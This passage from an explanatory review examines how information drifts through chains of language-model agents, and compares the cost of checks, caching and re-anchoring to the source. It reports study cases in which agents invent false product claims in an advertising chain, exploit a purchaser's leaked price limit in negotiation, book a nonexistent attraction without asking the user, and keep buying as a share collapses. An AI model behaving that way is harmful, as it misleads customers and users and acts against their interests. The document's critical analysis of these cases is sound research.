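Hintze and colleagues tested four image generators with four describing models, running each of the 16 combinations 40 times. All combinations again produced groups of similar images, with slight differences between them. The describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in step size and the image generator for only 0.2%. Each combination stayed the same throughout a run, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the models change midway. But every loop alternated between an image generator and a describing model, and still converged.

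### People and models in one chain

People and models might complement each other better than two models do. In *Who Remembers What?*, Acharjee, Aich and colleagues (2025) built TransTrace, a dataset of 700 summarisation chains, using more than 200 paragraphs from news, medicine, law, Wikipedia and science. Each chain with only people or only models had five summaries of 50 to 60 words, each based only on the one before.

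The paper's main finding is that a model preserves meaning well when it refines a summary written by a person. The table compares that arrangement with three others. Entailment is measured from the source to the final summary, and BERTScore measures similarity using embeddings. Higher scores are better for both.

| Who writes the summaries | Number of summaries | Entailment | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
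| People | 5 | 0.457 | 0.621 |
| Llama 3 | 5 | 0.735 | 0.701 |
| A person, then Llama 3 | 2 | 0.802 | 0.770 |
| Llama 3, then a person | 2 | 0.819 | 0.755 |

The abstract describes 700 five-step chains, but the mixed chains have only two summaries each. They may score higher because they have three fewer rewrites. A fair comparison would need chains of two people and chains with two calls to the same model.

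The order made little difference either. The chain that started with a person had the higher BERTScore, and the chain that started with Llama 3 had the slightly higher entailment score. Acharjee and colleagues suggest that models can improve summaries by people, but they do not report how good those summaries were before the model rewrote them. The model also did not see the original paragraph, so it could restore a missing detail only by guessing.

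Mixing people and models wasn't necessary for a high score. Compound Beta, one of five models or systems tested alone, had an entailment score of 0.822 after five summaries, slightly above both mixed chains. The paper nevertheless states that the mixed chains surpass the chains with only models.

The entailment scores don't register omissions. The paper also reports an index for the spread of invented content, but in seven of the eight columns of results this equals 1 minus the entailment score, so it provides no independent confirmation. On the paper's measure of drift per hop, where higher means more drift, people scored 0.243 and the models between 0.113 and 0.206, which contradicts the claim in the conclusion that chains with only models drifted most. The introduction mentions chains that combine different models, but the results tables do not include any.

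### How much do different models differ?

Parallel versions are most useful when the agents have different weaknesses. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) examined how much models resemble one another when they have no source to follow. The study collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time.

The average embedding similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and a version of GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, reached 0.81. Asked to describe a collection of phone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average. The researchers warn that a group of models may offer less diversity than its size suggests.

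A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers to the same request usually are. Jiang and colleagues give 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers from the whole collection, but they describe this range as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, selected pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

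Much of the similarity in the original study may therefore come from answering the same question in a similar form. Some of it remains unexplained, because answers in that study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Neither study compared the models with people, who might also produce many similar metaphors.

Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the request for a metaphor about time with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. Others compared it to a sculptor, a pickpocket, a weaver or a candle, and some offered several comparisons. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and they found that changing the prompt reliably increased measured diversity.

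Drawing more samples makes these rare answers more likely to appear. The candle appeared in 17 answers, or 2.3%. If every answer had that chance of including it, a set of five answers would contain at least one candle 11% of the time, and a set of fifty would 69% of the time. However, a majority vote would still almost always return the river.

Both studies concern invention, so their results apply only indirectly to faithful rewriting. Three summaries of the same watch report should resemble one another because they share a source. Agreement is harmful when the summaries share a mistake or omission. Neither study measured this, but the experiments with multiple-choice questions found that different models often agree on wrong answers.

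### Voting, merging and learning from two predecessors

How a pipeline combines parallel versions determines which losses it can repair. Suppose each of three summaries has a 30% chance of including an unusual caveat and, independently, a 10% chance of including one particular invented claim:

| Rule for the combined text | The caveat survives | The invented claim appears |
|---|---|---|
| Use a single summary | 30% | 10% |
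| Keep what at least two summaries include | 22% | 2.8% |
| Keep what any summary includes | 66% | 27% |

Voting removes most invented claims but makes the caveat more likely to be lost. It can also increase convergence, since the versions are most likely to agree on the common and expected parts of a text. Keeping every claim makes the caveat more likely to survive, but keeps the invented claims too. A pipeline can avoid this trade-off by keeping every claim at first, then checking those that appear in only some versions against the source and removing any that the source doesn't support. This check will still miss a caveat that all three summaries omit.

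The pipeline can also combine versions at every hop. In such a design, two agents work side by side, and each receives both texts from the hop before. Suppose an agent includes any claim it finds in either text with a probability of 90%. The claim disappears from the pipeline only if both agents drop it at the same hop, which has a probability of 1% if they err independently. After n hops, the chance that a particular text still contains the claim is

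0.9 · 0.99ⁿ⁻¹

This gives 86% after five hops and 82% after ten, compared with 59% and 35% in an ordinary chain with the same agents. The design doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the two texts together can carry more information about the source than either one alone. But an invented claim can also spread even if it appears in only one of the two texts.

Eriksson and Coultas (2012), in *The Advantage of Multiple Cultural Parents in the Cultural Transmission of Stories*, tested a similar arrangement with people. Participants received either the same story twice from one predecessor or one version from each of two predecessors. In both written and spoken chains, more of the story survived with two predecessors. Because everyone received two tellings, repetition alone can't explain the advantage. The advantage may be smaller for language models if two agents tend to drop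 the same details.

In Lee and colleagues' study of company filings, letting an agent choose between two independent summaries was not significantly better than using a single summary with the same improved prompt, possibly because the agent had to accept a whole summary and couldn't combine a caveat from one with a comparison from the other.

A direct test for language models could run two chains per document and compare results when the chains do and don't exchange texts after each hop. Both conditions would use the same number of model calls, but agents in the exchange condition would read more text. A third condition could give each agent two copies of the same predecessor's text, as in the experiment with people, to separate the benefit of independent versions from that of reading twice as much.

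## What do the countermeasures cost, and when is closeness to the source the wrong aim?

Parallel chains, gates and re-anchoring all require models to read more text. Suppose a 20,000-token source passes through five agents in sequence, and each writes 1,000 tokens for the next. If only the first agent reads the source and the other four read their predecessor's text, the pipeline uses 24,000 input tokens. If those four also read the source, it uses 104,000.

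An auditor model that compares a text with the source reads both, which total 21,000 tokens. Comparing once, after the first hop, raises the text-only total to 45,000 tokens, and comparing after every hop raises it to 129,000. Three parallel text-only chains, plus an agent that merges their final texts without rereading the source, use 75,000. These totals leave out the agents' instructions, which are usually short, and any retries.

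By this count, giving every agent the source uses more than four times as many tokens as text-only handoffs. Huang and colleagues similarly object to letting every agent in their advertising chain see all the intermediate texts. They expect this to reduce drift but substantially increase token use, though they did not measure the increase.

### What caching changes

Prompt caching makes rereading a source cheaper. The provider stores the processed beginning of a prompt and charges less when a later request begins with the same text. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5, one of the company's large models, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens as of October 2026. Storing text for five minutes costs $5 per million tokens, and each later reading costs $0.20 per million. Storing the 20,000-token source therefore costs 10 cents, and each further reading costs 0.4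 cents, the same as reading a new 1,000-token handoff.

The table gives the cost per document in cents. The last column also includes the cost of output, assuming 1,000 tokens per agent and 500 per comparison.

| Arrangement | Input tokens | Input, no caching | Input, with caching | Input and output, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only handoffs | 24,000 | 9.6 | 9.6 (nothing to reuse) | 19.6 |
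| One comparison after the first hop | 45,000 | 18.0 | 12.4 | 23.4 |
| Three parallel chains and a merge | 75,000 | 30.0 | 16.8 | 48.8 |
| Full source at every hop | 104,000 | 41.6 | 13.2 | 23.2 |
| Comparison after every hop | 129,000 | 51.6 | 15.6 | 30.6 |

Caching cuts the extra input cost of giving every agent the source from 32 cents to 3.6 cents. Three parallel chains then become the most expensive option, up from the middle of the ranking, because they produce three times as much text and caching doesn't discount output.

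The single comparison and the full source cost almost the same, but the comparison becomes more expensive if the auditor writes more than 400 tokens. If the auditor used three reasoning tokens per token of source, a ratio that many models exceeded in *AbsenceBench*, it would produce 60,000 tokens for one comparison. That would cost $1.20 at the output price, about five times as much as the whole pipeline with the source at every hop.

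OpenAI's prices give a similar ranking. For GPT-6 Astra, input tokens cost $10 per million, or $12.50 per million to write to the cache and $1 per million to read from it. Sending the full source at every hop costs 104 cents in input without caching and 37 cents with it, compared with 24 cents for text-only handoffs.

Using a cheaper auditor changes the cost ranking more than caching does. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, costs $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of this length and $0.50 per million output tokens. If Opus 5.5 writes all the texts and Haiku compares each one with the source, the total is about 21 cents even without caching. That makes the arrangement that uses the most tokens cheaper than a single comparison by Opus. Whether it is good value depends on how many errors Haiku misses.

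Checks by an ordinary program use no model tokens, so comparing figures after every hop leaves the input at 24,000 tokens. Running the program on a rented server also costs little. Anthropic charges $0.05 per hour for running code beyond a free monthly allowance, with a five-minute minimum (about 0.4 cents). A program is therefore the first check to add for numbers, dates and required fields, but checking for changes in meaning still requires an auditor model.

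### When agents can share a cached source

The savings depend on how the developer builds the prompts. Anthropic's documentation explains that the beginning of a new request must match the stored text exactly, and that the system reprocesses everything after the first change. If each prompt begins with the agent's role ("You are the advertising designer"), the source that follows can't come from the cache. The source therefore has to come first, identical at every hop, followed by the role and the predecessor's text.

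Even this may not be enough if the agents use different tools. *Prompt Caching (beta)*, an older Anthropic guide, says the stored text starts with tool definitions, followed by system instructions and then messages. In that order, the text for an agent that can send email begins differently from the text for one that can't, so each needs its own stored copy of the source. Giving every agent the same tools would solve the problem, but then every agent that reads the source could also send email.

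Different models can't share a stored copy either. Lu and colleagues found that verification works best with a model from another family, so a good auditor's first reading is often billed at full price. The table's figures for parallel chains also hold only if the first chain stores the source before the other two request it. If a person takes longer than five minutes to approve a text, the stored copy may expire. Storage for an hour costs $8 per million tokens with Opus 5.5 and raises the input cost of supplying the full source at every hop from 13.2 to 19.2 cents.

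### Waiting time

Waiting time depends mainly on how many calls must run in sequence. Suppose each agent takes 20 seconds and each comparison takes 10. Text-only handoffs take 100 seconds, which rises to 110 with one comparison and 150 with a comparison after every hop. Three parallel chains and a merge take 120 seconds if the provider runs the chains at the same time, so they increase the waiting time much less than the price.

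Giving every agent the source adds the time to process a longer prompt, but no extra calls. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes a significant reduction in that time but gives no figures, so a developer has to measure the reduction.

Comparisons don't always have to delay the chain, because the next agent can start while the auditor is still reading. Five comparisons then add only the 10 seconds that the last one takes. If the auditor finds a fault, the pipeline discards the work already under way and repeats the hop. This works well if alarms are rare, but with a false alarm rate of 10% at each of the five hops, about 41% of faultless runs would be interrupted at least once.

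Developers can also pay more for speed or less if they can wait. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Opus 5.5 that produces output up to 2.5 times as quickly at twice the price. Its batch service halves the price for work that isn't urgent. An office with ten thousand complaints could send the first hop for all of them as one batch, then the second, but it would have to wait for each batch to finish before starting the next hop.

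### Who gets to read the source

A source may contain names, medical details or a price that the company doesn't want to reveal. Only the first agent reads the full source when handoffs are text-only, but all five agents read it when it is included at every hop, and any of them could put a confidential detail into its output. Comparing the output with the source after every hop uses more tokens but exposes the source only to the first agent and the auditor. If the auditor comes from another provider, a second company also receives the source.

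A separate experiment by Huang and colleagues illustrates how an agent may exploit information it doesn't need. A supplier and a purchaser, both language models, negotiated a price over up to ten rounds. In some runs, the supplier also learned that the purchaser was in a hurry, that it had no other supplier, or the most it could pay. When the supplier knew that maximum, it captured up to 56% of the possible gain from the trade in one version and 68% in the other, the highest shares the researchers observed.

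The effect varied. A vague hint about urgency slightly lowered the supplier's share in one version, and firmer knowledge almost prevented agreement in the other. Each condition had three runs, and the task rewards exploiting an advantage, so the result doesn't give a leak rate for document pipelines. But it shows why an agent that writes to suppliers shouldn't receive a full purchasing report that contains the maximum price.

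Wang and colleagues' disclosure trials showed that advising an agent to use discretion offers little protection. Removing the material before the agent sees it is safer. A program can replace names and account numbers with placeholders before the first hop and restore them at the end, or each agent can receive only the passages its task requires. Both options weaken re-anchoring, because an agent can't restore a limit from a passage it never received.

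### Extra context and duplicated work

Seeing more of the original material can also make agents do one another's work. Huang and colleagues had an allocator divide a market report on a new coffee shop in a university district among three workers. The allocator always saw the user's request, and in half of the 18 runs the workers saw it too. The three requests ranged from one that named three separate sections to one that asked for a general overview and strategy, and each ran three times under each condition.

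GPT-5 then rated how much the workers' tasks and texts overlapped, from 1 for distinct work to 10 for near copies:

| Request | Only the allocator saw it | The workers saw it too |
|---|---|---|
| Three named sections | 3, 1, 4 (mean 2.7) | 3, 2, 3 (mean 2.7) |
| Competitor analysis and pricing | 3, 6, 4 (mean 4.3) | 7, 6, 8 (mean 7.0) |
| General overview and strategy | 4, 2, 2 (mean 2.7) | 2, 5, 3 (mean 3.3) |
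| All nine runs | 3.2 | 4.3 |

Huang and colleagues say duplication was consistently higher when workers saw the request. It was higher on average, but there was no difference for the clearest request, and most of the overall difference comes from the second request. Without the second request, the means are 2.7 and 3.0, and a single run could eliminate that difference.

The second request had two parts to divide among three workers. The allocator could have left one worker idle, but it created overlapping tasks. Workers who also saw the request may have tried to fulfil all of it rather than just their own part, although the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

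The workers wrote in parallel, and they saw a request for work rather than a document to preserve. The result is therefore more relevant to re-anchoring agents to a user's instructions than to a source text. In either case, it is sensible to label the original as reference material and state the agent's task separately.

### When the source is wrong

All these measures treat a difference from the source as a fault. Suppose the source gives Watch A's battery life as 51 hours because someone reversed the digits of 15. An agent that checks the laboratory's records and changes the figure to 15 has improved the text, but a gate that compares the text with the source will restore the 51. Stronger anchoring makes this kind of error harder to correct.

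Huang and colleagues describe a pipeline that carried a user's mistake through to a booking. The user wanted to visit Rhode Island to see the remains of the "Colossus of Apollo". When GPT-4o was given this request directly, it pointed out that the ancient statue stood on the Greek island of Rhodes. When the same model was the planner in a chain of AI travel agents, it added a museum visit to see the Colossus to the itinerary, and the next agent confirmed museum entry. Checking the itinerary against the request would have revealed little wrong, because the itinerary includes the attraction the user asked for.

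In 12 runs with this and three other ambiguous requests, the first agent in the pipeline never asked for clarification. By the researchers' count, the model on its own asked for clarification on all four. But the planner also had a different task, which was to turn any request into an itinerary, so the handoffs alone may not explain the difference.

### When the source is out of date

An instruction that is correct when the user gives it can be harmful an hour later. Huang and colleagues tested this with three agents that traded shares. An analyst interpreted the news, a planner proposed a decision and a third agent turned it into an order. All three saw the user's initial instruction, but preserving or increasing the user's money took priority over following it.

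In one scenario, the user put 90% of the money into TechCorp and forbade any sale "no matter what happens". The chief executive then resigned over an accounting scandal, the price fell by 15%, analysts recommended selling, and the exchange finally halted trading. In the other, the user bought shares in a biotech firm because of a rumoured takeover. The supposed buyer then announced a different deal, the shares fell by 60%, and the firm denied any talks. Each scenario had six runs.

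| Scenario | Never sold | Sold late | Adapted early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on selling | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Rumoured takeover | 0 | 6 | 0 |

In one of the four runs without a sale, the agents kept buying as the price collapsed and stopped only when trading stopped. Huang and colleagues conclude that rigid strategies are almost unavoidable in this system, but every run included the initial instruction, so the experiment can't show how quickly the agents would have sold if nobody had told them to hold. In the takeover scenario, the analyst also misread bad news as good, which would have delayed a sale under any instruction.

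The researchers also didn't vary how often the agents saw the instruction, so the results don't show that re-anchoring makes agents more rigid. A user who writes that agents should sell "under no circumstances" may mean it. The agents had reason to stop buying and ask the user, which would have respected the user's wishes without treating an old instruction as final.

### When the text is supposed to change

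Many pipelines are meant to produce something unlike the source, such as an advertisement, a children's version or a recommendation. Their output should stay close to the source in some properties but not in others.

One run of Huang and colleagues' advertising chain shows the difference. The source described a phone with 25-watt charging, water resistance in fresh water only, and a 10x digital zoom that reduces picture quality. The first agent kept these limits. The second wrote that users could zoom "without fear of losing quality" and called the charging "lightning-fast". The third polished both claims without correcting them.

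GPT-5 counted both the zoom claim and "lightning-fast" as drift, the first as a fabrication and the second as an exaggeration. The zoom claim is false, and a customer can check it. "Lightning-fast" is ordinary advertising language, and a client might have asked for it. The agents had no list of permitted changes, so the experiment can't show how many of the 24 exaggerations the researchers counted were unwanted. A usable brief would let agents change tone and length but require them to keep the conditions on every performance figure they state.

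### Separating authorised changes from drift

A pipeline can allow legitimate changes without giving up its checks if it records them. The source gets a version number, and only certain people or agents may issue a new version. Each change has an entry in a log:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | 2, replaces 1 |
| Old wording | The battery lasted 15 hours in the laboratory. |
| New wording | The battery lasted 13 hours in the laboratory. |
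| Reason | New measurement after a software update |
| Evidence | The laboratory's second test report |
| Approved by | Head of the laboratory |

A gate then compares each text with the current version. It accepts 13 hours, rejects 15 as outdated and rejects 12 as drift. It checks changes in tone or length against the brief. Any other difference needs an approved entry before the text can move on. The pipeline must also find earlier conclusions that depend on the old figure, such as "enough for a 14-hour flight". A provenance record makes these easier to find.

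The agent that makes a change shouldn't approve it. A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any edit, and the trading analyst's misreading of the news shows that even a sincere reason can be wrong. But requiring too much evidence for a change makes agents as rigid as the trading agents were. Huang and colleagues suggest setting thresholds in advance for when new evidence should trigger a review of the strategy, but they did not test this.

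How a source is versioned also affects how much processing it needs. Editing a figure near the start of a cached source means reprocessing everything after it. Adding the correction at the end preserves the cached part but leaves both figures in the prompt, and an agent may use the old one.

None of the experiments described so far tests such a log. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* comes closest because it compares summaries with a separate list of permissions, but it measures only unwanted changes. A test would need to mix approved updates and unapproved alterations of similar size in the same documents, then count how many updates the gate blocks and how many alterations it lets through.

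### One early comparison or the source at every hop

Suppose a developer uses Opus 5.5 for every call in the five-hop pipeline and can spend 24 cents per document. With caching, that covers either one comparison after the first hop (23.4 cents) or supplying the full source at every hop (23.2 cents), but not both. Without caching, it covers neither. The two options cost nearly the same, so the choice depends on how many errors each leaves in the final text.

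Let a be the number of errors per 100 documents that arise at the first hop, and b the number at each of the other four. The early comparison finds and repairs a share g of the first group and none of the rest, which leaves

a(1 − g) + 4b

With the source at every hop, suppose each later agent repairs a share u of the errors it receives. An error from the first hop then meets four agents that might repair it, and an error from the last hop meets none. The number left is

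a(1 − u)⁴ + b[(1 − u)³ + (1 − u)² + (1 − u) + 1]

The table assumes 40 errors per 100 documents and a comparison that repairs 60% of those it sees:

| Where the errors arise | Left by the early comparison | Repair rate u at which the full source does equally well |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 at the first hop | 16 | 20% |
| 20 at the first hop, 5 at each later one | 28 | 13% |
| 8 at every hop | 35 | 6% |

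If errors arise throughout the chain, agents with the full source need to repair only a few of them to do better than an early comparison. This advantage shrinks if all agents overlook the same errors. In the extreme case, where later agents never repair what the second one missed, the repair rate they need in the first row rises from 20% to 60%.

The value of g is just as uncertain. If g is only 37%, as it was for omissions with the better method in Fox and colleagues' medical test, the rate in the first row falls from 20% to 11%. Both formulas also leave out new damage, such as an auditor changing a correct figure to a wrong one, or the gaps that may have lowered the quality of Singh and Pawar's gated reports.

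A developer can estimate these quantities on a sample of documents before choosing. Comparing the text with the source after each hop gives a and b. Planting errors gives g for the auditor and u for the agents, and tracking those errors over several hops shows whether later agents catch what earlier ones missed. The planted errors should include omissions as well as altered facts.
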